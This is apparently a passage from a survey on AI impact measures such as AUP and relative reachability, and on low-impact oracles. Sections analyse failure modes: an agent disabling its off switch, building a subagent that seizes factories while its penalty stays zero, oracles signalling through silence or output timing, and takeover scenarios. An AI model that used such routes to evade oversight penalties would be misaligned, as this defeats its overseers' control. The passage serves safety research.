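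Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested agents in five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Reaching the goal (or, in one world, rescuing a vase) earned 1 point, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random number of points between 0 and 1. The table compares an agent with no penalty, one with relative reachability and a baseline of inaction from the start, and one with AUP and a stepwise inaction baseline.

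| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

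AUP passed all five tests mostly because it counts gains as well as losses and uses stepwise inaction as its baseline. Its use of goals instead of states mattered little. When the researchers made AUP count only losses, it failed the off-switch test, and when they changed its baseline to inaction from the start, it put the vase back. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used stepwise inaction and counted gains. They considered AUP more practical because it needs only a way to estimate progress on each auxiliary goal, while relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, which soon becomes too many to compute.

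More surprisingly, random goals worked, and five were enough in the crate world. If the agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They took the result as evidence that the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve.

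The off-switch test also exposed a weakness in the one-step comparison. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 point. A simpler AUP agent, which learned by trial and error without a model of its world, disabled the switch for this reason. The agent that passed used inaction rollouts. In the rollout without the action, the switch turns the agent off, so the difference is large.

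### SafeLife

The five worlds had dozens of states each. *SafeLife* is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid creating or destroying cells, and it can disrupt a pattern just by walking up to it, because no cell next to the agent is born or dies. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the test as a benchmark for research on side effects, and said that relative reachability and AUP both needed more work before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

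Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP there the following year. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The grid also contained fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignored. The researchers scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to the side-effect score.

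The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. It first wandered at random and collected 100,000 pictures of its surroundings. A neural network then learned to compress each picture into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward, then about 3.9 million more learning the real task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent learned the task with the same algorithm and no penalty.

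| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Safety penalties don't usually raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent to learn faster, although they don't know how an arbitrary goal could do this. They also tried an agent that was penalised for every difference from the starting state. It did less damage than the AUP agent in two of the three worlds where nothing changed by itself, but it consistently earned less reward. It usually earned no reward where new cells kept appearing.

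The results are less stable than they look in the table. In a second set of runs on the first task, side effects fell to just over half of the unpenalised level instead of 28%, and the reward was 98%. The size of the benefit also varied with the grids the researchers happened to generate. In most experiments, they tested the agents on the same grids used for training. When they drew a new grid for every episode, side effects tended to rise, though they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent.

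In the small worlds, the agent had caused fewer side effects with more auxiliary goals, but in *SafeLife* it did worse with four or eight than with one, and the researchers could not explain why. A cruder kind of random goal, which didn't use the neural network, gave little protection on three of the four tasks. The experiments show that AUP can work in a world with billions of states, but not how to choose a goal that will make it work.

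### Who chooses the goals?

Random goals become impractical as the world grows, even though they seem to free AUP from human values. An agent can't learn to pursue an arbitrary assignment of points to billions of states. Turner and his colleagues anticipated this problem in 2019 and suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate factory equipment. Those skills would serve as auxiliary goals during a more ambitious job. The agent would then tend to avoid damaging vases, floors or machines without needing a rule about them.

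This proposal is attractive, but it depends on the designer's choice of vases, floors and machines. An agent with those goals might poison a river if doing so didn't affect the vases, floors or machines. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest giving some states more weight than others, and learning the weights from people. Both approaches still need some information about what people want, though far less than a full account.

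Dividing by SCALE cancels any factor that applies to all the goals, but multiplying the points for just one goal by 1,000 makes that goal dominate the total. The division can also give equal damage very different scores. Suppose there are 100 vases and one auxiliary goal for each. Breaking the first vase removes 1% of what the agent could achieve and scores 0.01. Breaking the last vase removes everything the agent could still achieve and scores 1.

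SCALE is easy to interpret when an action ends the episode. In the small worlds, reaching the goal did this, so the agent could achieve nothing further on any auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equalled SCALE, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished, whichever random goals it had.

### Harm the measures can't see

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions yield the same product, and the one with the least waste may produce something toxic while another releases only oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant down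 and a low one still allows the toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

AUP can avoid the mistake if one of its auxiliary goals depends on clean water. Lindner and colleagues accept this but point out that the designer would need goals that reflect people's priorities in every situation the agent might meet. Specifying the penalty would then be difficult in the same way as specifying the task reward.

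They find another problem in AUP's use of inaction rollouts. When a robot considers jumping across a gap, the rollout simulates it taking off and then doing nothing to prepare for landing, so a safe jump gets the penalty for a crash. They recommend simulating the robot's actual plan instead. That would correct the penalty for the jump, but it would also give an agent credit for cleaning up a mess before it had done so.

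They also doubt that designers can find a good weight by experiment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had suggested starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful, so that the first useful behaviour is also cautious. But suppose the agent does nothing when λ is above 0.12 and causes damage when it is below 0.10. A designer who starts at 1 and halves the weight each time will try 0.125 and then 0.0625, skipping the safe range between 0.10 and 0.12.

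Lindner and colleagues propose also using the penalty as an alarm. When a plan has both a high task reward and a high penalty, the agent would ask its designer instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The designer could then approve a new bridge and refuse a toxic reaction, even if both had the same score. This works only if the measure detects the effect and the designer has time to answer.

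### An agent that builds a helper

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might exploit this by building a second agent, or subagent, to act for it while its own score stayed the same.

Suppose an AUP agent could earn 40 points on one auxiliary goal and 60 on another if it did nothing. If it built a powerful robot that obeyed it, it could earn 100 points on either goal. The two values would change by 60 and 40, so the penalty would be large. But the agent could instead build a robot that pursues the main task, ignores all further orders, and helps or obstructs the agent just enough that it could still earn exactly 40 and 60 points. Neither value would change, so the penalty would be zero.

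The robot can now seize every nearby factory. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs no penalty for anything the robot does, because the robot carries on whether or not the agent acts. Relative reachability is even easier to evade, because it ignores gains in options. An obedient robot takes no options away from the agent, so the agent doesn't have to limit its power over the robot.

This argument assumes the agent can do two difficult things. It has to build the robot without its own prospects changing much at any stage, and a half-built robot that would still take orders could bring a large penalty. It also has to predict its own score accurately enough for the robot to hold that score steady. A weak agent probably couldn't do either, but an impact measure is supposed to restrain a very capable agent, and greater capability makes both easier.

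A more direct fix would be to measure what people can achieve instead of what the agent can. If the robot seizes the factories, their owners lose options, regardless of what happens to the agent's options. The agent would then need a model of people and how they might act, which is much harder to supply than a handful of random goals. A designer could instead forbid the agent from building anything that isn't subject to the same penalty, but would have to define "build" to cover ordinary programs, instructions to other machines and perhaps requests to people.

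### Low-impact objectives since 2020

Turner later wrote in an online discussion that he wasn't optimistic about designing low-impact AI by giving it an explicit low-impact objective. He still defended the concept, which he explained in terms of what people can achieve, and said he was offering a way to understand low impact, not a method for building low-impact AI.

Others have kept parts of the method. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes a version of AUP in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The impact term works with the agent's beliefs, because the agent can't observe the whole state of the world:

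BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

Each of the k auxiliary utilities u_i gives a state a score between 0 and 1. One of them might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Here b is the agent's current belief about the state of the world, b′ is its prediction of the state after its action and any human reply, and E is a utility's average score under a given belief. If the agent is 90% sure the switch works now and 60% sure it would work afterwards, that utility contributes 0.3 before the division by k.

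Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these utilities with only small errors and plans well enough, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step stays below a calculable limit. To get this guarantee, Nayebi gives low impact priority over the task, whereas Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh, so that an agent could break eggs to make an omelette. Under Nayebi's method, breaking eggs counts as a failure if any auxiliary utility depends on whole eggs. The method also uses the agent's belief before it acts as the baseline, so changes that would have happened anyway can add to the penalty.

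Nayebi deals with subagents by requiring every agent that the first one creates to inherit all five utilities. That rules out Armstrong's robot as long as the rule is followed and the robot counts as a new agent. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the rewritten agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The paper's low-impact signals suit conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and it lists long-running agents that use tools as unfinished work.

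Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP formula to language-model agents. They name three obstacles in the original: the agent must find the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the Q-values with scores from overseer models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default.

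The weight then adjusts itself as the agent works:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps undo one violation, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near one in ten.

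Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Five copies of a smaller model, each checking for one kind of wrongdoing, oversaw a larger model for 100 steps in each of ten runs. In one game, the larger model's violation rate was 21.5% without oversight and its average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, a change well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5.

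The overseers in these games judged honesty, fairness and harm, so the penalty no longer measured lost options and kept little of AUP beyond its comparison with a default action. The method also needs feedback after each step on whether the agent did harm, and it controls an average rate of harm. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which were the original reason for wanting an impact measure.

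*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests office agents and counts unauthorised changes instead. Models with similar success rates made such changes at very different rates. DeepSeek V3.2 met the user's goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item to be changed belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another program, as when it stood alone or the main risk was contact with outsiders.

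Counting violations can give a very different result from counting lost options. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also adds a comment to the linked internal ticket. If someone can delete the comment, relative reachability and AUP would give it a score close to zero, yet the benchmark counts it as a violation. Nobody can take back the reply to the customer, which the user requested.

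## An answer is an effect: the oracle's dilemma

An office agent sends some messages that nobody can take back, but most of its work is easier to undo. An oracle only gives answers, and nobody can make a reader unlearn one. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* pointed out in 2008 that advice is an oracle's means of acting on the world, and that an AI with weaker means of acting can do less for anyone. Adding an impact penalty turns this remark into an argument:

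1. An answer helps only if somebody acts differently because of it.
2. A capable oracle foresees how people will act on its answer.
3. A penalty on foreseeable, significant change counts that difference.
4. So either the oracle says nothing useful, or its designers must allow it a large effect.

The first premise is nearly true. Some people ask how a proof works only to understand it, and a doctor may be glad to hear that she chose the right treatment even though her patient's treatment doesn't change. But information improves a decision only if at least one possible answer would have changed it, and people would build an oracle mainly to improve decisions.

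The second premise has a more important exception. Yudkowsky asks in the 2008 essay whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of answering. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no model of its users. It would foresee no effect and incur no penalty, and it is still useful. But the penalty wouldn't make such a machine safer, because harmful answers would incur no penalty either. And an oracle that advises on medicine or economic policy needs to know how people behave, for example to predict whether patients will finish a course of tablets.

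The third premise depends on how the designer measures significance, and for total variation distance it has an exact form.

### One doctor and one question

Suppose a doctor has to choose between treatments A and B and has nothing to go on, so she picks the right one 50% of the time. The patient survives with probability 0.9 on the right treatment and 0.4 on the wrong one. She asks an oracle whether A is right. The oracle is 95% sure that it is and answers "yes", and she follows the answer. The patient's chances of survival are

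Without the answer: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

With the answer: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875

The gain is 0.225. If survival is the only measured variable, the total variation distance between the world with the answer and the world without it is also 0.225. In general, for any benefit b that scores every measured outcome from 0 to 1,

E(b | answer) − E(b | no answer) ≤ total variation distance

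The proof uses a theorem from the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), which implies that outcomes from the two worlds can be paired so that the two members of a pair differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. The benefit differs only when the outcomes differ, and then by at most 1, so the average gain can't exceed the proportion of pairs that differ. In the doctor's case, the patient survives either way in 65% of pairs and dies either way in 12.5%, and the answer saves the patient's life in the other 22.5%.

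If the designer forbids any answer with a distance above 0.01, survival can rise only from 0.65 to 0.66, so the doctor can pick the right treatment 52% of the time instead of 95%. The oracle could produce that 52% rate by answering about 4% of such questions, chosen at random, and leaving the rest blank. If the list of variables also includes which treatment the patient receives, the answer changes the probability of treatment A from 50% to 100%, a distance of 0.5, and the same cap lets the doctor be right only about 51% of the time.

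The inequality is also the reason to want a cap. If b scores harm instead of benefit, a cap of 0.01 guarantees that expected harm rises by no more than 0.01. Tightening the cap therefore lowers the limit on both help and harm.

### A sneeze, a theorem and a break-up

The discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact* produced three thought experiments about an oracle's answers, and each goes wrong in a different way. In the sneeze case, the answer itself is harmless, but the oracle then destroys Florida to offset the effect of having saved it from a hurricane.

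Wedrifid accepted that even a perfect reasoner would struggle to predict a hurricane from a sneeze. His more plausible example was asking an oracle whether a program stops, because the oracle can foresee each step from a theorem to a new energy technology before it answers. It also predicts, from its knowledge of psychology and economics, that the technology will lead to one of a few very different futures. The oracle has been told to change as little as possible, but neither answering nor refusing to answer satisfies that instruction.

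Yudkowsky said he would have used the example of an answer that predictably causes a researcher to leave their partner, after which the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. He preferred this example because it looks less like an intended use of the oracle. A researcher who asks whether a program stops isn't trying to end a relationship, so the break-up is plainly a side effect. But a laboratory may want its oracle to provide a new source of energy. An impact measure counts both outcomes as foreseeable changes and can't distinguish the one people wanted from the one they didn't.

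Limiting the size of an effect doesn't help, because the limit would allow the break-up, which affects two people, and forbid the energy technology, which affects billions.

Christiano thought his method couldn't get an AI to minimise the impact of its answer, and he didn't consider that a realistic goal.

### Silence is also a message

A commenter in the 2012 discussion argued that an oracle can't avoid having an effect by never answering, because even turning itself off has one. Its creator would probably build another AI with different restrictions, and the first oracle couldn't control what that AI did. The commenter expected turning off to have greater consequences than most answers about whether a program stops.

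One reply uses an empty output as the null action. A random event occasionally replaces the oracle's real output with an empty one. If researchers destroy all traces of the oracle's reasoning without looking at them, they can't tell whether the oracle chose an empty output or the random event caused it. They therefore react the same way in both cases, so the measured impact of choosing an empty output is zero.

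Suppose the random event blanks one answer in 1,000, and the oracle chooses to leave one question in ten blank. Researchers who see a blank screen can then be 99% sure that the oracle chose it. They might decide that the question is important and spend a year on it. The oracle incurs no penalty for this, because the researchers would have done the same after a random blank. The definition therefore lets the oracle avoid a penalty by staying silent, even though its silence can change what people do.

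Readers can also learn what silence means. Suppose the doctor now picks a treatment first and asks whether it is right. Confirming a correct choice doesn't affect the patient, but correcting a mistake does, so an oracle with a strict penalty would say "yes" to correct choices and leave the screen blank otherwise. The doctor would notice the pattern and start switching treatments whenever the screen was blank.

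A blank screen now means "no". It still has no penalty, because a random blank would also make the doctor switch. But "yes" now has a large measured effect, because it prevents a switch that a blank would have caused. The oracle would start leaving the screen blank for correct choices too, and the doctor would learn to ignore blanks. Confirming correct choices would then have no penalty again. The oracle can't settle on one way of answering, because the measured effect of each answer depends on what its readers have learned to expect.

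### Turning down the dial

A designer who finds the oracle too quiet can lower μ, the weight on the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to turning a dial and don't consider it especially safe. As in Lindner and colleagues' example, a step down might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one, even after a million steps where nothing happened.

They also give a reason why there might be no useful range. People may report and discuss the mere fact that the AI did something, and this could influence AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict these effects, every action, even a harmless one, has a high impact.

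The doctor's question shows how this can happen. Suppose the oracle's only task is to keep this patient alive. It can stay silent, answer, or take over the hospital and everything else that might endanger the patient. The takeover makes survival certain. Compared with silence, answering raises the probability of survival by 0.225, and the takeover raises it by 0.35. Let R be the total variation distance, and let the takeover have the maximum R of 1. If nobody hears about the answer, its R is 0.225. If the answer is 95% certain to make the news, and the same report would never appear without it, R is at least 0.95, which is the value used in the table.

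| μ | Best plan if nobody hears about the answer | Best plan if the news probably spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Silence | Silence |
| 0.5 | Answer | Silence |
| 0.3 | Answer | Takeover |
| 0.1 | Takeover | Takeover |

If the news doesn't spread, the oracle answers the question for any μ between about 0.16 and 1. Above 1 it is always silent, because the gain from an answer can't exceed R. If the news probably spreads, the oracle stays silent when μ is above 0.35 and chooses the takeover when μ is lower, so no value of μ makes it simply answer.

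This example relies on R having a maximum. The news alone brings R close to that maximum, so the takeover adds only 0.05. A measure without a maximum could give the takeover a much larger R than the news, and some settings would then produce an answer. The range of safe settings would still be narrower than if nobody heard about the answer, because the news adds to the penalty for answering.

### One answer, many scores

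The table below scores the answer "yes" under the measures discussed so far, ignoring any news coverage. Where a measure needs a list of variables or goals, the table uses the smallest list that includes the patient, unless noted otherwise.

| Measure | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Any physical effect at all | Infinite, as for every other action |
| Foreseeable effects within an hour, if she reads the answer later | About 0 |
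| Coarse graining, largest change in one group | 0.225, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with thirty irrelevant fifty-fifty variables on the list |
| Total variation distance | 0.225, or 0.5 if the list includes the treatment |
| Importance to different goals | At least 0.5 |
| Detectability, using 1 − R | Almost 1 if the answer stays on record |
| Shape of the future | Variance of survival falls from 0.23 to 0.11 |
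| Relative reachability | 0 for states of the oracle's own machine, 0.11 for the patient's survival or death |
| AUP | 0 for goals about the oracle's own machine, up to 0.35 for a goal about the patient |
| Learned from people's judgements | Probably low |

The importance measure gives at least 0.5 because the designer can add facts. If A is the right treatment and the doctor would otherwise have chosen B, the patient's chance of survival is 0.4 without the answer and 0.9 with it. Detectability is high because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI was on.

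The figure of 0.11 for relative reachability comes entirely from the patient's death becoming harder to bring about, which the measure counts as a loss. It ignores gains, so the higher chance of survival doesn't offset this. The probability of death falls from 0.35 to 0.125, and averaging that drop of 0.225 over the two states gives 0.11.

AUP's score depends on timing. If the doctor can wait, the oracle can stay silent for one step and still save the patient by answering at the next, so answering now changes nothing. If she has to choose immediately, staying silent loses the chance to help, and the score is 0.225 divided by 0.65, or about 0.35.

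The zeros for relative reachability and AUP are the most worrying entries. Both measures depend on what the oracle can still do, and answering a question doesn't change how easily it can print text. The answer might leave a reader with a false belief or lead her to stop checking things for herself, but the score is still zero if neither the states nor the auxiliary goals include her. AUP can partly correct this because it penalises gains as well as losses. If a reader comes to trust the oracle more, it can more easily achieve any goal she could help with, but this raises the score only if the designer has included such a goal.

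### What people do with the results

Turner defines low impact by what people can achieve, which seems to suit an oracle better. In an online discussion, someone asked him about a low-impact AI that runs experiments whose results people then use to build a high-impact AI. Turner thought his concept still worked, because by the end of the experiments the AI hasn't changed what people can achieve, and they are responsible if they later build something dangerous.

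This is how people usually think about teachers and reference books. But people ask an oracle questions because they expect the answers to let them do something they couldn't do before. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that "what people can achieve" can be read in two ways. It could mean anything a person could physically do. The doctor could always have prescribed A, and the researchers could have typed out the design for the new power source by chance, so the answer gives them nothing new. Or it could mean only what people are likely to do, in which case the answer changes a great deal. The participant thought that the first reading was closer to what Turner meant, but that an AI would use the second to evaluate its own impact.

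Holding people responsible also doesn't make the outcome safer. A commenter in the 2012 discussion considered an oracle that could affect the world outside its box only through a short answer. He thought it would be safe apart from what people did with that answer, and he would have switched it on only if access were limited to himself and a few people he trusted. He thought giving a superintelligence's knowledge to unreliable people could be as dangerous as releasing an unreliable AI.

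### A limit between one life and a whole society

The best reply to the dilemma is that the designer can set a higher limit, since nobody fears an oracle that saves one patient. If the limit is above the value of one life and below any change to society as a whole, the oracle can help the doctor but can't take over the hospital or the country.

Total variation distance is a poor measure for this purpose because it depends only on how much probabilities change, regardless of how much the events matter. An answer that raised the probability of human extinction by 0.9 percentage points, and changed nothing else on the list, would have a distance of 0.009 and pass a cap of 0.01. The doctor's answer has a distance more than twenty times the cap.

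A designer can fix part of this by measuring only large-scale variables. Suppose the list contains annual deaths in the doctor's county, which average about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Saving one patient with probability 0.225 changes the distribution of this number by a distance of only 0.0009. The inequality still holds, but it applies only to benefits that depend on the measured variables, and this patient's survival is no longer one of those variables. So an answer can be very useful to the person who asked and still have almost no measured impact. The third premise is false for such an answer, so the dilemma doesn't arise.

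It returns when many people use the oracle. For the next table, we assume that the oracle helps a number of similar patients in the county each year.

| Patients per year | Deaths avoided on average | Total variation distance for county deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 0.74 |

With a cap of 0.01 on its total effect, the oracle has to stop after 11 patients. With a cap of 0.5, it can help about 600. If the designer capped each answer separately, the oracle could help everyone, but nothing would limit the total effect. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about many low-impact AIs with a large joint effect also applies to one AI that gives many answers.

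The same arithmetic that allows unlimited help for patients applies to influence over voters. Suppose 10 million people consult an oracle before an election, and its answers raise each person's chance of voting for Alice from 50% to 50.1%. The distance for each voter is 0.001, well below the cap. If people vote independently, Alice gains 10,000 votes on average, about six times the standard deviation of her total, and the distance for the total is 0.998. Real voters respond to the same news and to each other, so the total is harder to predict and the distance would be smaller, but the effect could still be large enough to decide a close election.

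The designer could add a second limit on the oracle's total effect on society. But this limit would also stop a medical oracle from reducing the national death rate, unless the designer removed deaths from the list or made an exception for that change. The designer would then be deciding which large changes people want, and impact measures were supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### How far a conversation moves people

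An oracle's total effect on society also depends on how much its answers influence each reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how much a single conversation can change a person's views or behaviour. The experiments used 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. In the first two experiments, AI persuaders shifted people's ratings 13.9 points more than the control conversation did.

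| Compared with | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | 4.2 |

The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and gave them the topics a week in advance.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

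These results support the claim that an AI can change what people do through text alone. They don't show how much an honest oracle would change people's behavior, because the researchers had told the models to persuade. They also give little reason to think people would notice if an oracle misled them, since the proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

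Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A measure based only on attitudes a year later would therefore show little impact, while one based on the largest change at any time, as Armstrong wanted, would count the full 12.9 points. The remaining effect could still matter across millions of users, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

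Results with the limited AI suggest that a designer could make an oracle less persuasive by making its replies shorter and slower. The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. With about 55 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. But it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated how much they had learned almost 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

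## Exempting the answer from the penalty

A designer could exempt an oracle's answers from the impact penalty instead of weakening them. The penalty would then allow the oracle to change the world by any amount through its answers, but very little by any other route. Armstrong and Levinstein defend this by arguing that people can describe the good they want from an AI much better than the harm it might do.

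### The same message, typed by accident

Armstrong developed the idea in *Reduced impact AI* (2013) using the example of a comet on course for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it. They ask a superintelligent AI, which can move around freely, for the coordinates. Armstrong wants the AI to supply them and then turn itself off, without doing anything else. An ordinary impact penalty would stop the AI from giving the coordinates, because saving the planet is an enormous effect.

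His solution is to compare two worlds that contain the same message, O. In one world, the AI is on and sends O. In the other, the AI is off, and random fluctuations in a noisy gas happen to type O on the output wire. Whatever people do after reading O, they do in both worlds, so those effects cancel out. Armstrong and Levinstein apply this to coarse graining by adding O to both conditions:

R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not-X, O)|

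In the earlier example, the oracle's "yes" raised a patient's chance of survival from 0.65 to 0.875, so R was 0.225. R now compares the oracle's world with one where the gas produced "yes" by accident. The doctor follows that message too, so the patient's chance is 0.875 in both worlds and R is 0. If the oracle also takes over the hospital and makes survival certain, R rises to 0.125, even if survival is the only measured variable. News coverage of the answer no longer adds to R, because reporters would write the same story about the accidental message.

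The 2013 version uses the detectability measure instead. If S is all the data that the ideal reasoner could examine 50 years later, the AI tries to keep its own estimate of this ratio low:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not-X, Õ, B)

B is background knowledge from before the AI might have been switched on. Õ is the same message as O, with the added condition that the gas typed it. If the ratio is close to 1, someone who already knows the message learns almost nothing more from S about whether the AI was on.

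Armstrong added that condition after Daniel Dewey pointed out a flaw. If the start signal fails and a sensible message still arrives, something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, probably switched the AI on. The comparison world would then contain an active AI, so a takeover might look normal.

A commenter doubted that the condition was enough. A message of one kilobyte has 8,192 bits, so random noise has about a 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶ chance of producing it. Almost any other explanation is more probable, including aliens who control the gas or a simulation that contains the AI. An AI that reasoned from such an explanation might decide that only its immediate surroundings were real and stop caring about damage elsewhere. The commenter suggested very short answers, which could plausibly appear by accident. A ten-bit message has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

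Another commenter suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate the missing art, engineering and people, give those people false memories, and overtake light that had already left Earth. He also liked the idea of examining a period, such as years 50 to 60, instead of a single moment.

### The message itself

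None of this restricts what O may contain. Suppose the oracle prints instructions for a self-copying machine and the doctor builds it. In the comparison world, the gas types the same instructions and the doctor builds the same machine, so R is 0, just as it was for "yes". Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their method confines the danger to the message but doesn't remove it.

Even coordinates could do harm. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* imagined the AI aiming the laser so that the comet shrank and changed course towards a particular city. Armstrong agreed that the output channel was unsafe and claimed only that it was the only unsafe part of the system. Designers therefore need another safeguard for it, such as a limit on the length of the output. If the laser has 1,000 positions in each of two directions, the AI needs only about 20 bits to choose one of the million combinations.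 That is far too few to describe a machine, but enough to choose the wrong target. Designers would also have to fix when the signal is sent, or the AI could vary the timing to send extra information.

One reader asked why this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single wire. Armstrong admitted that, for the moment, there was little difference. But another commenter thought that a box gets weaker as the AI gets cleverer, because even a computer with no network connection gives off sound and radio waves, whereas an AI whose goal is to have little impact gets better at achieving it. This advantage depends on the impact measure being right, since a cleverer AI also gets better at exploiting a wrong one.

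Armstrong also considered reducing the penalty for effects that pass through the message instead of removing it. But a smaller penalty would discourage good and bad answers equally.

### Someone else might have written it

Armstrong and Levinstein next propose replacing the gas with a substitute author. If the AI stays off, the substitute writes a message on the same subject from inside the same box, so a coherent message is no longer strong evidence that the AI was on. The substitute could be a chatbot, a computer emulation of a human brain, or a person. A person could later reveal who wrote the message, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest someone who is about to die or has sworn eternal silence. *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015) also considers a volunteer who takes amnesia pills afterwards.

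The penalty now also covers the answer's content. If the AI printed instructions for a self-copying machine and the stand-in would never have done so, the two worlds would differ and R would be high. But the AI gets the lowest penalty by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which makes its advice no better than the stand-in's.

Christiano thought that a simpler arrangement could achieve the same thing. In the comments on Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015), he proposed choosing at random between five procedures:

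1. With probability 1%, nobody runs the AI.
2. With probability 1%, the researchers run the AI and shred its output.
3. With probability 1%, the AI and a person both write an answer, an evaluator sees the AI's, and the researchers shred both.
4. With probability 1%, they do the same but show the evaluator the person's answer.
5. With probability 96%, they use the AI's answer.

One penalty covers everything the AI does besides answering, and depends on how well a hypothetical observer could distinguish the first procedure from the second. The other covers the answer, and depends on how well the evaluator can distinguish the third from the fourth. The scheme doesn't require anyone to die or stay in a box. The AI must not know which procedure the researchers have chosen, or it could behave well only in the 4% of cases that affect its penalties. Christiano wasn't optimistic about preventing side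 effects this way. The AI's answers would also still be no better than a person's.

### A thousand stocks

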